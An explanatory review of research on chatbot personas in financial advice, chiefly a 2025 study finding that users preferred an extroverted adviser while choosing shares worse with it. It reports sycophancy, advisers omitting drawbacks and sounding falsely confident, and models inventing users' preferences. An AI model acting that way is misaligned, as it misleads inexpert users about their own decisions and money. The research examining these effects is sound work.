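# Trust in confident, extroverted AI advisers that give inexpert users worse advice

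## Advisory chatbots, their personas and what trust in them means

An advisory agent is a conversational AI system that people consult before making a decision. People may prefer an agent that serves them worse. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) found that participants in an investment exercise were more willing to use a chatbot with an extroverted manner than one with a conscientious manner, although their choices were closer to an expert's when they used the conscientious one.

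Most advisory agents are ordinary chatbots that people ask for advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that roughly 6% of a sample of one million conversations with the company's model, Claude, were requests for such advice. It counted only people who asked what they themselves should do ("Should I…?"), not those who wanted general information. Health and wellness made up 27% of these requests and personal finance 11%. Pew Research Center (2026), which also counted looking up information, found that 34% of Americans use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons.

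The quality of advice, unlike that of information, depends on who is asking. A volatile share may suit a young investor willing to take risks but ruin a retired couple. Advice quality here means how well the advice serves the user's own aims, judged independently of the user's opinion of it. A good adviser therefore has to find out what the user needs, a stage of the conversation that researchers call preference elicitation.

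### How a language model gets a persona

A persona is the personality style a system shows in its language. A language model writes by continuing the text it is given, so the simplest way to give it a persona is to describe one in instructions that come before the conversation and that the user usually never sees.

Chatbot personas can be described with the Big Five, psychology's standard description of personality. *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2026) summarises the five traits as openness (curiosity and creativity), conscientiousness (organisation and diligence), extroversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (cooperation and warmth) and neuroticism (anxiety and distress). Each trait has its own everyday adjectives, which makes it easy to turn into an instruction. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) took a published list of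 70 adjectives, arranged in opposites such as silent and talkative, and extended it to 104. Qualifiers like "a bit" and "extremely" set the strength in nine steps. For moderately high extroversion, the instruction describes the speaker as energetic, talkative, bold and assertive, among other things. For extroversion slightly below the middle, it describes the speaker as a bit silent and a bit timid.

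The method works, at least on questionnaires. The researchers had each model rate itself on a 300-item personality test, and in eleven of twelve models the score closely followed the requested level, with average rank correlations of 0.80 or more. On a scale of 1 to 5, the median extroversion score of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, rose from 1.02 at the lowest setting to 4.90 at the highest. But a high score for talkativeness proves little when the model has just read the word "talkative", and *BIG5-CHAT* (2024) objects to using questionnaires both to create a personality and to check it. The social media posts that Serapio-García's team had the models write are better evidence, because separate software judged the personality in them. Scores for conscientiousness and neuroticism also shifted somewhat even when the instruction targeted another trait, which matters for advice.

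In an invented example, a user has £10,000 to spare for five years and asks whether to invest it in a company that makes hospital scanners. An extroverted chatbot might answer, "Great question! Sales grew 12% last year and hospitals love these scanners. This could be a really exciting one for you, so let's work out how much to put in!" A conscientious chatbot might answer, "Sales grew 12% last year, but profit fell, and the share price has halved twice in ten years. For money you need back in five years, I would put in a small part at most."

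The cheerful answer is more energetic, but it also leaves out the falling profit and the price swings. It could have included them and stayed just as lively, as in "Sales are up 12%, which is great, but watch out, profit fell and the price has halved twice in ten years!" Some older chatbots were designed to keep style separate from content. Rahman and Desai describe a set of extroverted, introverted and neutral versions whose makers wrote every line by hand, keeping the information constant and varying only things like length, emojis and exclamation marks. A language model composes each answer afresh, so changing its style may also change the information it gives.

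Instead of using adjectives to give a model a personality, some designers write it a short biography, though Rahman and Desai point to studies in which such backstories introduced stereotypes along with the personality. Others train the model further on dialogues that display the desired trait, as in *BIG5-CHAT*, so that its manner no longer depends on an instruction. Training costs more and requires access to the model's internal parameters, which the makers of closed models withhold.

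An advisory agent has a manner even if nobody has written a persona for it, because model makers train their models' manner themselves. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on artificial relationship dilemmas to reduce sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy), and Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the drop the new data caused, because a lot else changes between versions.

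### Extroversion, warmth and expressed confidence

Extroversion, warmth and expressed confidence easily blur into a single impression of a likeable expert. An extroverted style is talkative, energetic, sociable and upbeat. Warmth is friendliness and care, shown in greetings, praise and empathy. Expressed confidence is how sure the adviser sounds, regardless of how likely it is to be right.

A chatbot's wording can convey confidence, extroversion or warmth separately. "Buy the index fund. Nothing else on your list comes close" is certain, but quiet and rather cold. "Ooh, fun one! I keep going back and forth, but maybe the index fund?" is cheerful and hesitant. "I'm sorry, losing that money must have hurt. Take your time over this" is warm without being lively. Sounding sure is also separate from being right, and calibration is how well the two match. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas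 and Lin (2026) treat confident and uncertain wording as cues about how an assistant presents its knowledge, which do not establish that an answer is correct.

In experiments, however, extroversion, warmth and confidence tend to occur together, partly because of how researchers build personas. The list of adjectives that Serapio-García and colleagues used puts "friendly", "assertive" and "cheerful" under extroversion, "kind" and "sympathetic" under agreeableness, and "unsure" under low conscientiousness. Using the full list to make a persona more extroverted therefore also makes it somewhat warmer and more confident.

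The extroverted adviser that Takayanagi and colleagues built combined even more traits. It was also high in agreeableness and openness, and low in conscientiousness and neuroticism. Low conscientiousness involves more than tone of voice, since its adjectives on the 104-word list include "irresponsible", "lazy" and "impractical", which few clients would want in an adviser. So a reported effect of "extroversion" may come from the persona's other traits.

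### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

Trust is an attitude that researchers divide into two kinds. Emotional trust is feeling comfortable about relying on an adviser, and trust in competence is believing that the adviser knows its subject. Takayanagi and colleagues measured emotional trust by asking participants how far they agreed with "I feel content about relying on this advisor for my decisions", and trust in competence with "The advisor has good knowledge of the stock". An adviser may score high on one and low on the other. For example, people may believe that a brusque specialist is competent but feel uncomfortable relying on them.

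Reliance is the act of following advice when making a decision, and it can be higher or lower than trust. Among Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year, 18% had used AI tools, according to Kemp's Gallup report, *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*. Yet only 3% of all adults had a great deal of confidence in AI's expertise with money, and no more than three in ten had at least some. Fortune's *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (2026) reports that the poll covered 5,075 adults, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. These figures compare guidance-seekers with all adults, so many of the doubters may never have tried the tools, and people who ask an AI for guidance don't necessarily follow it. But even among millennials, about a quarter of whom had used AI this way, just 36% had at least some confidence in it. Price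 probably explains part of this, since a chatbot costs little and a young person may be unable to afford a professional adviser.

Following advice is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, and rejecting it is a mistake only if the advice is right. That gives two error rates:

overreliance = P(follow | advice wrong)

underreliance = P(reject | advice right)

The vertical bar means "given that". A user who follows all the advice has an overreliance of 1 and an underreliance of 0, and a user who ignores it all has the reverse. Each looks perfect on one measure, so a study that reports only one can mislead. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people sort good AI advice from bad, of which 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance.

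A little arithmetic shows why a high level of trust is neither good nor bad until somebody has measured the advice. Suppose a user cannot tell good advice from bad, follows a share *f* of it regardless, and otherwise decides alone. Let the adviser be right with probability *q* and the unaided user with probability *s*. The user then ends up right with probability

*f·q* + (1 − *f*)·*s* = *s* + *f*·(*q* − *s*)

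If more trust changes behaviour, it raises *f*, the rate at which the user follows advice. This helps only if the adviser's accuracy, *q*, is higher than the user's own, *s*. Take a user who is right 55% of the time alone. With an adviser who is right 80% of the time, raising *f* from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the user's accuracy from 67.5% to 77.5%. With an adviser who is right 40% of the time, the same change lowers it from 47.5% to 41.5%. Overreliance rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in both cases, even though the user's accuracy improves in the first.

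An inexpert user, who lacks the subject knowledge to judge the advice on its content, is likely to have a low *s*, so even a mediocre adviser may be better than none. The fair test of a persona therefore compares it with the same system under a different persona, and "worse advice" need not mean advice that is worse than none.

Users who can tell good advice from bad can do better than their adviser. An adviser might answer two-thirds of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a user might follow its advice two-thirds of the time. The user's final decisions are all right if the user rejects exactly the wrong answers, but only 33.3% are right if all the rejected answers were correct. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives these as the two extremes for a single level of reliance, so how often people follow an adviser is a poor measure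 of how well they do.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) measures this skill in cases where user and agent first disagree, because if they agreed from the start, the final decision is no evidence that the advice had any influence. It looks at how often users who began with a wrong answer switch to right advice, and how often users who began with a right answer keep it despite wrong advice. Most of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review likewise asked people to decide once before they saw the advice and once after. This design is sound but suits some real consultations poorly, since a person who knows nothing about bonds may have no first answer to change. The review also found that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or paid online workers, often on tasks unrelated to their own knowledge or interests.

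### The argument in four premises

The worry about appealing advisers can now take a form precise enough to test:

1. A persona can worsen the advice that an advisory agent gives.
2. The persona can raise users' trust in the agent.
3. Inexpert users do not notice the difference in quality.
4. Their trust leads them to act on the advice.

An appealing persona can lead people without expertise to make worse decisions than a plainer persona would, and this will not show in how satisfied they are.

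Any one of the premises can be false while the others are true. A persona may change an adviser's tone but not the substance of its advice, as in the hand-written chatbots, in which case the extra trust does no harm. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence from outside finance that personas can change substance too, since putting trait adjectives before the test questions affected more than style. Alternatively, people may enjoy a cheerful adviser without being any more likely to believe what it says.

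Inexpert users may also be more alert than the argument assumes. Biswas and Lin examined 368,644 user replies to chatbots' checkable claims or recommendations. In 28.7% of them, users asked the chatbot to support its answer or disputed it. That is a fair amount of scrutiny, but the transcripts do not show whether users questioned the answers that needed questioning.

People can follow bad advice without trusting the adviser much, which is another reason to doubt the link between trust and action. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) mentions user error and the wish to avoid responsibility as other sources of overreliance. Anthropic found that some people told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Someone in that position may act on poor advice whatever the adviser's manner, and changing the persona would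 then prevent harm only if it improved the advice.

The premises also have to hold for the same persona and the same people. Suppose one study finds that careless personas make advice worse and another finds that warm personas win trust. The conclusion follows only if a single persona does both, with users who cannot tell that the advice is worse.

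## The 2025 experiment with extroverted and conscientious financial advisers

Takayanagi and colleagues tested most of this argument on the same participants in a study they presented at SIGIR 2025, a leading academic conference on search and recommendation systems. Participants consulted a chatbot about company shares. The researchers scored their resulting choices and asked them what they thought of the chatbot.

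### How a consultation worked

Takayanagi and colleagues recruited 64 people, though they gave the number as 60 in their conference talk. They said the participants all came from universities in Britain and Japan and were paid £10 an hour. In the persona study, 31 participants each consulted two advisers, one extroverted and one conscientious. The rest took part in a companion study, where one adviser tailored its advice to the client and the other did not. Every adviser ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model from Meta.

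Participants played an assigned investor and did not invest real money. The researchers had written three investor profiles (growth-oriented, conservative and risk-taking) with the help of financial experts. One describes Jason Matthews, a married 30-year-old without children who works in IT at a mid-sized insurance company. He plans cautiously and likes resilient companies that pay regular dividends, which are cash payments to shareholders.

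Because participants play a fixed character, experts can write down in advance what he wants and which shares suit him. If participants had asked on their own behalf, nobody could have said which answer was right for each of them.

Each consultation began with questions about the client's investment preferences. *FinPersona* (Takayanagi, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype with the same two stages. Its adviser works through a list of topics: the client's favoured industries, taste for dividends, tolerance of economic swings, and preference for "growth" shares (in companies that investors expect to expand fast) or "value" shares (in companies that look cheap relative to their earnings). It explains terms the client does not know and stops asking questions when it judges that it has enough information.

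A language model then condensed the conversation into a client profile. In the second stage, the participant and adviser discussed four shares one at a time. The adviser could draw on share prices and summaries of earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss its results with analysts. Afterwards the participant ranked the four shares by how likely they would be to buy them, and rated the adviser on a seven-point scale. The seven items covered emotional trust, trust in competence, willingness to use the adviser, overall satisfaction, whether the adviser understood the participant's needs, whether its suggestions were good, and whether it provided financial knowledge. The participant then repeated the procedure with the other adviser.

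### What the two personas contained

Each persona combined all five traits, although the labels "extroverted" and "conscientious" refer to only one trait each. The extroverted adviser was also low in conscientiousness. In the prototype, each trait has two opposite values, and the software combines the five choices into one instruction for the model.

Five traits with two possible values each allow 32 personas, and the experiment compared two of them. The most informative addition would have been an adviser that was both extroverted and conscientious. If its users had chosen as well as those of the conscientious adviser, then the extroverted adviser's carelessness, not its liveliness, would have explained why its users chose worse. Unlike experiments that vary a single trait, this one cannot separate the two effects.

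### Scoring a ranking of four shares

The researchers measured decision quality with Spearman's ρ (rho), a number that expresses how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other, and people who rank at random score 0 on average. For *n* items without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between an item's positions in the two rankings, and Σ means that the squared differences are added up. With four shares, *n*(*n*² − 1) is 60, and the formula shrinks to

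ρ = 1 − Σ*d*² / 10

Takayanagi and colleagues' conference poster lists the experts' ranking for Jason: Coca-Cola, Walmart, JPMorgan Chase, Amazon. Suppose a participant playing Jason ranks the shares Coca-Cola, Amazon, Walmart, JPMorgan Chase after a lively conversation about Amazon's cloud business. Coca-Cola is in the right place, so its *d* is 0. Amazon is two places too high, which adds 4 to the sum of squared differences, and Walmart and JPMorgan Chase are each one place too low, which adds 1 each. The sum is 6, so ρ is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4.

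So a participant can put the least suitable share second and still score 0.4. Participants averaged less than that, scoring 0.122 with the extroverted adviser and 0.26 with the conscientious one. These scores correspond to squared differences of about 8.8 and 7.4, where guessing gives 10 and a perfect ranking gives 0. Participants did better with the conscientious adviser but did not do well with either.

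The gap of 0.138 between the two personas is also smaller than it may look. Swapping two neighbouring shares in anyone's ranking changes ρ by at least 0.2, so the personas differ by less than one such swap per person on average.

### Rankings, ratings and language

The researchers also grouped the consultations by whether preference elicitation had succeeded, meaning that the adviser had correctly identified at least half of the client's preferences.

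| Adviser | All consultations (ρ) | Elicitation succeeded (ρ) | Elicitation failed (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extroverted | 0.122 | 0.243 | −0.286 |
| Conscientious | 0.26 | 0.365 | −0.025 |
| Personalised, no persona | 0.310 | 0.481 | −0.228 |
| Not personalised, no persona | 0.110 | – | – |

(For the extroverted adviser after successful elicitation, the running text of the paper has 0.26 where its table has 0.243, apparently a slip.)

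The conscientious adviser did better in both groups. If the overall figures are plain averages over the consultations, elicitation must have succeeded about 77% of the time with the extroverted adviser and 73% with the conscientious one. The extroverted adviser therefore seems to have understood its clients about as often, and its users probably lost accuracy later, when they discussed the shares.

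Comparisons between the two studies are weak evidence because different people took part in each. Users of the extroverted adviser scored about the same as people whose adviser ignored their preferences, as if the persona had cancelled the benefit of personalisation. Users of the conscientious adviser did no better than users of the personalised adviser without a persona.

Participants nevertheless preferred the extroverted adviser. They rated their willingness to use it at 5.462 out of 7 on average, against 4.885 for the conscientious one (p = 0.005, meaning a difference this large would be very unlikely if the persona had no effect). On their poster, Takayanagi and colleagues describe participants as 11.88% more likely to use the extroverted adviser. That figure is roughly the percentage difference between the two average ratings, and nobody measured how often people would actually use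 either adviser. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. The same opinions on a scale from 0 to 6 would have produced a gain of about 15%, so it is clearer to say that the ratings differed by a little over half a point.

The evidence on trust is weaker. Emotional trust was significantly higher for the extroverted adviser only among participants whose preferences the advisers had elicited successfully (5.235 vs. 4.706, p = 0.034). Trust in competence was about the same for both advisers. Satisfaction was somewhat higher with the extroverted adviser, which the researchers mention in their abstract, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.179).

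Participants felt more willing to use the extroverted adviser, and some felt more comfortable relying on it, but they did not think it knew more about the shares.

To see what might have caused the preference, the researchers compared the advisers' language. The extroverted adviser used more positive words and fewer uncertain ones, and it tended to pass over a share's drawbacks. Seven of the 31 participants described it as assertive. It therefore expressed more confidence, although confidence was not one of its specified traits. Readers often take a confident tone as a sign of knowledge. This could explain part of the preference, but then trust in the adviser's competence should have risen too.

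The missing drawbacks may explain the poorer rankings. To put Amazon below Walmart, Jason has to hear what is wrong with Amazon for someone like him. An adviser that describes something exciting about all four shares gives him little basis for ranking them, even if everything it writes is true. The language analysis fits this explanation but does not prove it, because the researchers did not test whether the rankings were worse in conversations where the adviser left out more drawbacks.

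### When the adviser misreads the client

How well the adviser elicited users' preferences affected their rankings more than its persona did. In the companion study, users of the personalised adviser averaged 0.481 when it had identified their preferences correctly and −0.228, worse than guessing, when it had not.

For comparison, the researchers had financial experts conduct the same interviews. The experts captured 85% of the preferences on average, and the language model captured 70%. Most of the gap came from the risk-taking investor profile, where the model captured 53% and the experts 89%. Both captured 78% for the growth-oriented investor, and for the conservative one the model captured 82% and the experts 89%.

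Some of the errors began with users contradicting themselves. In one example from the talk, a participant asked for "non-cyclical" shares, those of companies whose business holds up in a recession, and later expressed interest in the "consumer discretionary" sector, which sells things people stop buying in a recession. Another liked companies with high growth potential but chose value shares when asked about investment style. A human expert might notice such contradictions and ask about them.

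The model tended to resolve a user's indecision without asking. When a user wavered between growth and value, it could record a preference for growth. It also invented preferences. One user asked for aggressive growth and accepted the risk, but the model recommended conservative shares that paid dividends, because the user had earlier mentioned stable companies and long-term investing.

Later studies have found similar faults in other systems. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a questioning model that, in one conversation, began every question with "You mentioned" and a preference the user had never expressed. Its developers had trained it on simulated users, which hid the fault by answering as if they had expressed those preferences. A student who is playing a role and does not know the vocabulary may well do the same.

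Stronger models still have this problem. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that frontier models systematically fail to detect when a person's stated preferences do not determine what to do, and may present an arbitrary choice as the person's own wish. According to *GUIDE* (2026), language models that elicit a user's preferences themselves do not explicitly represent their uncertainty about those preferences. It recommends using them as the conversational front end of a more structured procedure.

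Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that an adviser does harm when it misunderstands its client, and they call poor elicitation worse than no personalisation. However, the user's own confusion could cause both the failed elicitation and the poor ranking of shares. A participant who confuses growth with value shares will probably mislead the adviser, and would also rank the shares badly with no adviser at all. To measure how much harm the misunderstanding itself does, researchers would have to give some advisers a wrong client profile at random.

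Even perfect elicitation would have covered only part of what makes an investment suitable. The prototype's list covers tastes in shares, and *FinPersona* leaves risk tolerance and time horizon for a later version. *One Size Fits None* (2026) points out that financial suitability standards require an adviser to consider a client's capacity for risk as well as their willingness to take it. For example, a risk-loving client who needs the money next spring should not have it in volatile shares. The paper found that models base their recommendations almost entirely on clients' reported risk tolerance and neglect their age, income and how soon they will need the money. It leaves open whether a longer conversation, in which the model asks for such facts, would help.

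### Could users tell good advice from bad?

The companion study gives better evidence on whether users notice poor advice. Personalisation nearly tripled the average ρ, from 0.110 to 0.310, a larger difference than the one between the two personas. Yet participants rated the personalised and non-personalised advisers similarly on nearly every item, and the only significant difference was that they thought the personalised adviser provided more financial knowledge. An earlier trial of the prototype with 20 people also found that personalisation led to more accurate decisions, but not necessarily to more satisfied users.

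From the two studies, Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that users "can not distinguish good and bad advice" and that personality, not accuracy, drives trust. Both conclusions are plausible. Participants got no feedback from share prices or experts while they ranked the shares, so they had to judge the advice from the conversation alone, as an inexpert user must in real life.

But similar ratings are weak evidence that people cannot tell the difference. With some thirty participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in ratings. The higher score for financial knowledge also suggests that participants noticed something. Every participant came from a university, so the study cannot show how much expertise would have helped. It might have helped less than one would hope, since *Beyond Turing Test* (Takayanagi, Takamura and colleagues, 2024) found that investment analyses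 written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, affected the decisions of professionals as well as amateurs.

### How well the conclusion holds up

The main finding is that people chose worse with the extroverted adviser but liked it more. The evidence that they chose worse is weaker than the evidence that they liked it more. Takayanagi and colleagues report no statistical test of the difference between 0.122 and 0.26. Random rankings of four items have a standard deviation of about 0.58 in ρ. If participants' scores varied that much, the average of 31 of them would have a standard error of about 0.10, and the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 0.15, slightly more than the observed difference of 0.138. By this rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about a third of the time.

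The calculation treats the two sets of scores as independent, although the same people produced both. If those who did well with one adviser also tended to do well with the other, the comparison is more precise than calculated here. Under the same assumptions, a study would need roughly 270 participants, about nine times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size. People may well have done better with one persona than the other by this much or more, but an experiment of this size cannot show it.

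The evidence that participants preferred the extroverted adviser is stronger, though the number of tests weakens it somewhat. The researchers compared the personas on seven ratings, once for all participants and once for those whose preferences the advisers had understood, but did not correct for making fourteen comparisons. If the personas had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be about one in two. The true chance is lower because people who like an adviser tend to rate it highly on everything, so the tests are not independent. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. The difference in willingness to use the adviser (p = 0.005) remains significant after correcting for seven tests (threshold 0.007) but not for fourteen (0.004). The difference in emotional trust (p = 0.034) is not significant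 under either correction.

The ratings may also come from fewer people than the reported 31. Each answer was a whole number, so each average must be a whole number of points divided by the number of respondents. No whole number divided by 31 gives the averages of 5.462 or 4.885, but 142 and 127 points divided by 26 do. The two averages for emotional trust similarly fit 17 people, with totals of 89 and 80 points. The researchers don't give these headcounts, which are inferred from the decimals. If they are right, the finding on emotional trust depends on a total difference of nine points among 17 people, and two or three people with a strong preference could account for most of it.

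Role-play makes both kinds of measurement harder to interpret. A participant who ranked the shares badly may have received poor advice, or may have forgotten what Jason wanted. The ratings came from students with nothing at stake, who responded to "I am willing to use this advisor" after a pleasant conversation about somebody else's savings. If their own pensions depended on the advice, people might accept a duller adviser, or they might want a cheerful one even more when markets fall and they are frightened. *FinPersona* cites a survey of nearly 19,000 investors who valued peace of mind and similar comforts above returns when dealing with financial advisers.

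Another limitation is that the researchers measured the quality of the users' decisions, not the quality of the advice. A distracted client may choose badly despite good advice, and a careful one may recognise bad advice and reject it. *Conv-FinRe* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for models that recommend shares, assesses the advice separately by having the model rank the shares itself. It compares this ranking with what a real person chose and with what would have suited that person, calculated by taking each share's average return and subtracting penalties for its volatility and its largest fall. The person's choices over a simulated 30-day period determine the size of the penalties. Models that did well by the calculated standard often failed to match what the person chose.

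The same idea would improve the persona experiment and would be easy to add. After each consultation, the researchers could ask the adviser to rank the four shares for the client and compare its ranking with the experts'. If the extroverted adviser ranked them well but its users ranked them badly, the problem would be how it communicated. If the adviser also ranked them badly, the persona would have damaged its judgement. Wang and colleagues' own standard is somewhat circular, because it derives a person's preferences from the same choices it then assesses. The data also came from only ten people.

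The experiment's most obvious limitation now is its model, Llama 3.1 8B, which was small when the team used it and is far weaker than current models. A better model might stay accurate while sounding cheerful, or notice when a client contradicts himself, but it might also be more persuasive. The 2025 figures give little indication of which of these would matter more.

### Replications and later work

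Neither an exact replication nor a follow-up user study by the same team seems to have appeared by late 2026. The first author's publication list, *Peer-Reviewed Conference Papers*, includes no such study, but it also omits the SIGIR study, so it is weak evidence.

The nearest independent test is a master's thesis from Taiwan, Chang's *Impact of LLM Introversion and Extraversion on User Choice Closure* (2025). Chang trained introverted and extroverted versions of Llama 3 8B, a model of similar size. In the experiment, 32 people used them to divide money between investment funds and to choose insurance for studying abroad. The extroverted version made people more willing to try high-risk assets, while the introverted one guided them towards medium-risk options. In the insurance task, the extroverted version also gave people a stronger sense that the decision was settled, and this sense was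 associated with satisfaction.

Chang's result supports the idea that an extroverted manner can change what people choose as well as how they feel about the adviser. It does not show that they chose worse, because the thesis compares the amounts of risk in their choices without comparing those choices to an expert's answer. A high-risk fund is a poor choice for Jason but perhaps a good one for a 25-year-old with a secure job.

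Other researchers have set the quality of the advice in advance. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two index funds, one better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund cut the share of correct choices by almost 30 percentage points.

In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) wrote advice for eight financial decisions, such as how to handle credit card debt or a large holding in a single share. They wrote each piece of advice in three styles, with the same figures, core reasoning and recommendation. One version used the neutral, impersonal voice of an AI assistant. Another used the measured tone of a professional planner and spelled out trade-offs and long-term consequences. The third imitated an online forum, with informal language and personal experience. Separately,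 the researchers varied whether the label giving the advice's source was correct, wrong or missing. The study had 285 American adults, nine times as many as the persona experiment. The researchers registered their plan in advance and corrected for multiple tests in many of their analyses.

The style changed how people judged the advice, largely regardless of the label. Participants found the professional and forum versions clearer and better suited to the situation than the neutral one, by 0.33 and 0.22 standard deviations respectively, and worried less that the advice might harm or mislead them. As with the extroverted adviser, people liked the forum version's wording but did not think its source knew more. They rated that source as less knowledgeable than the neutral one.

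Yet people preferred the professional version when they saw all three side by side, even without labels. This is evidence against a simple theory that liveliness wins people over, since a measured tone and explicit trade-offs are closer to what one would expect from a conscientious adviser than from an extroverted one. The two experiments do not directly contradict each other, because Kapadia and colleagues showed people a single written answer, while Takayanagi's participants held a whole conversation, in which a dull partner may be more tiresome. Kapadia and colleagues also did not test an extroverted persona. Their design was cleaner but still did not completely separate style from content. Independent readers found potentially important extra information in five of the eight sets, mostly in the forum versions, whose anecdotes added details.

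Developers have continued to refine adviser personas. *Fund2Persona* (2026) builds them from the disclosure documents of investment funds and uses language models to judge the results. To check these judgments, 15 people with experience in finance or investing compared pairs of personalised answers. The models chose the same answer as the human in 78.7% of cases, where chance would give 50%. This is reasonable evidence that the models' choices match people's preferences, but it doesn't show that the preferred answers are better advice, and the persona experiment gives a reason to check whether they are.

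The 2025 experiment establishes only that a change of persona made people more willing to use an adviser, with no sign that they chose better with it or believed it knew more. A company that chose its adviser's persona by asking users which one they would rather use would have picked the extroverted one, with no evidence that it served them better. The best guess from these data is still that the extroverted adviser served them worse, but 31 students and one small model are not enough to settle it. The experiment also leaves the last premise untested. Participants ranked the shares only once, after the advice, so nobody can tell how closely they followed the adviser or whether those who trusted it more followed it more closely.

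## Extroverted and warm styles: what they do to users' trust

The extroverted adviser in the 2025 experiment was lively, but also friendly, curious and careless, so any of these traits could explain why people liked it. Researchers who varied such traits more selectively have found little sign that liveliness alone makes people trust a chatbot. The evidence for friendliness is somewhat better, although some of it may only show that people dislike rudeness.

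### Treating computers as people

People responded socially to chatbots long before the programs were very capable. ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum introduced in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by using simple text-matching rules to turn users' statements into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary knew how limited the program was but still asked for privacy to continue talking to it. Rahman and Desai trace the research that followed, in which experiments by Clifford Nass and colleagues showed that people, even experienced users who deny it, apply social rules to computers. For example, people are polite to computers and share personal information in return when a computer shares information about itself.

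Psychologists had also proposed that people are drawn to those who resemble them (similarity-attraction), which predicts that extroverts will prefer an extroverted machine. Nass and Lee found this for computer voices, though the effect was weaker in text. *A Survey of Personality, Persona, and Profile in Conversational Agents and Chatbots* (2024) summarises a much larger test, which covered 57,000 conversations with a commercial chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each customer to an introverted or extroverted version, and software estimated the customer's own extroversion afterwards. Customers talked for longer and bought more when the chatbot's personality matched their own. But if the software based its estimates on what customers wrote to the chatbot, the measured similarity may reflect enjoyment instead, because people who enjoy a conversation may pick up the other side's wording.

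Other experiments contradict the idea that people trust advisers who resemble them. Isbister and Nass found that people tended to prefer a computer character whose personality complemented their own. Spagnolli and colleagues found no significant benefit from matching a health assistant's personality to the user's. Kuhail and colleagues matched an advisory chatbot to users on three traits, and only extroversion made much difference. If people do trust advisers who resemble them, an extroverted persona would win over extroverts and put off introverts, with little effect on average.

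In *User Perceptions of Extraversion in Chatbots after Repeated Use*, Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues (2022) gave 34 people three chatbots that differed only in how extroverted they were, for four days each. Most participants preferred the extroverted chatbot, but they wrote significantly more to the introverted one. Perhaps a talkative partner leaves people less to say, which would be a drawback in an adviser that has to learn what its client needs. Participants did not see the introverted chatbot as introverted, however, so the study in effect compared a lively chatbot with two fairly ordinary ones. People may also prefer a chatbot's company without trusting what it tells them.

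### How much personality people want

Rahman and Desai measured trust in a study that asked 150 American adults to plan a one-day summer trip to New York with a text chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. Three versions of the chatbot expressed all five traits at a low, medium or high level, with emotional stability replacing its opposite, neuroticism. The high version was therefore lively, kind, organised, curious and calm at once. Fifty people used each version for up to ten minutes.

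Participants rated the medium version best. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 5.30 for the low version, 5.79 for the medium and 5.52 for the high. The medium version scored significantly higher than the low version on all six measures, including trust, but significantly higher than the high version only on perceived intelligence (p = 0.039 after correction for multiple tests) and likeability (p = 0.006). On trust, the medium and high versions did not differ significantly (corrected p = 0.379), and neither did the high and low versions. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the medium version as significantly better than both extremes on all six measures.

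Participants trusted the medium version more than the low version by about half a standard deviation, and more than the high version by about a quarter. A study would need roughly 210 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller gap. So the experiment shows that people trust a flat, cold and disorganised chatbot less than a moderate one, but not whether exuberance reduces trust. Some participants disliked the high version, though one found it great. Another called its personality "exhausting", compared it to a teenage cheerleader and thought it made the AI less credible.

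Rahman and Desai also tested similarity-attraction, using all five traits together. They scored the match between a user and a chatbot as

match = 1 − *D* / √80

where *D* is the distance between their personalities: the square root of the summed squared differences on the five traits, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The largest possible distance is √80, so the score runs from 0 to 1. People who matched their chatbot better trusted it more, with a rank correlation of 0.29.

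The design partly guarantees this result, however. The medium chatbot counted as 3 on every trait, so no user could differ from it by more than 2 points on any trait, and the match score could not fall below 1 − √20/√80 = 0.5. With the other two versions, it could fall to 0. Users of the medium version therefore always matched their chatbot fairly well, and they also trusted it most, perhaps for unrelated reasons. Once the researchers controlled for the version, the match explained only another 2.5% of the variation in trust, which was barely significant (p = 0.049).

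The experiment raised and lowered all five traits together, so it does not show which of them people were responding to. People may have trusted the low version less because it was disorganised or anxious, rather than because it was quiet.

### Separating friendliness from liveliness

It is hard to change one of a model's personality traits without changing others. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), extroverted and introverted versions of a model took a standard personality test. They differed strongly in extroversion, but their other traits also shifted, in much the same way as these traits correlate in people.

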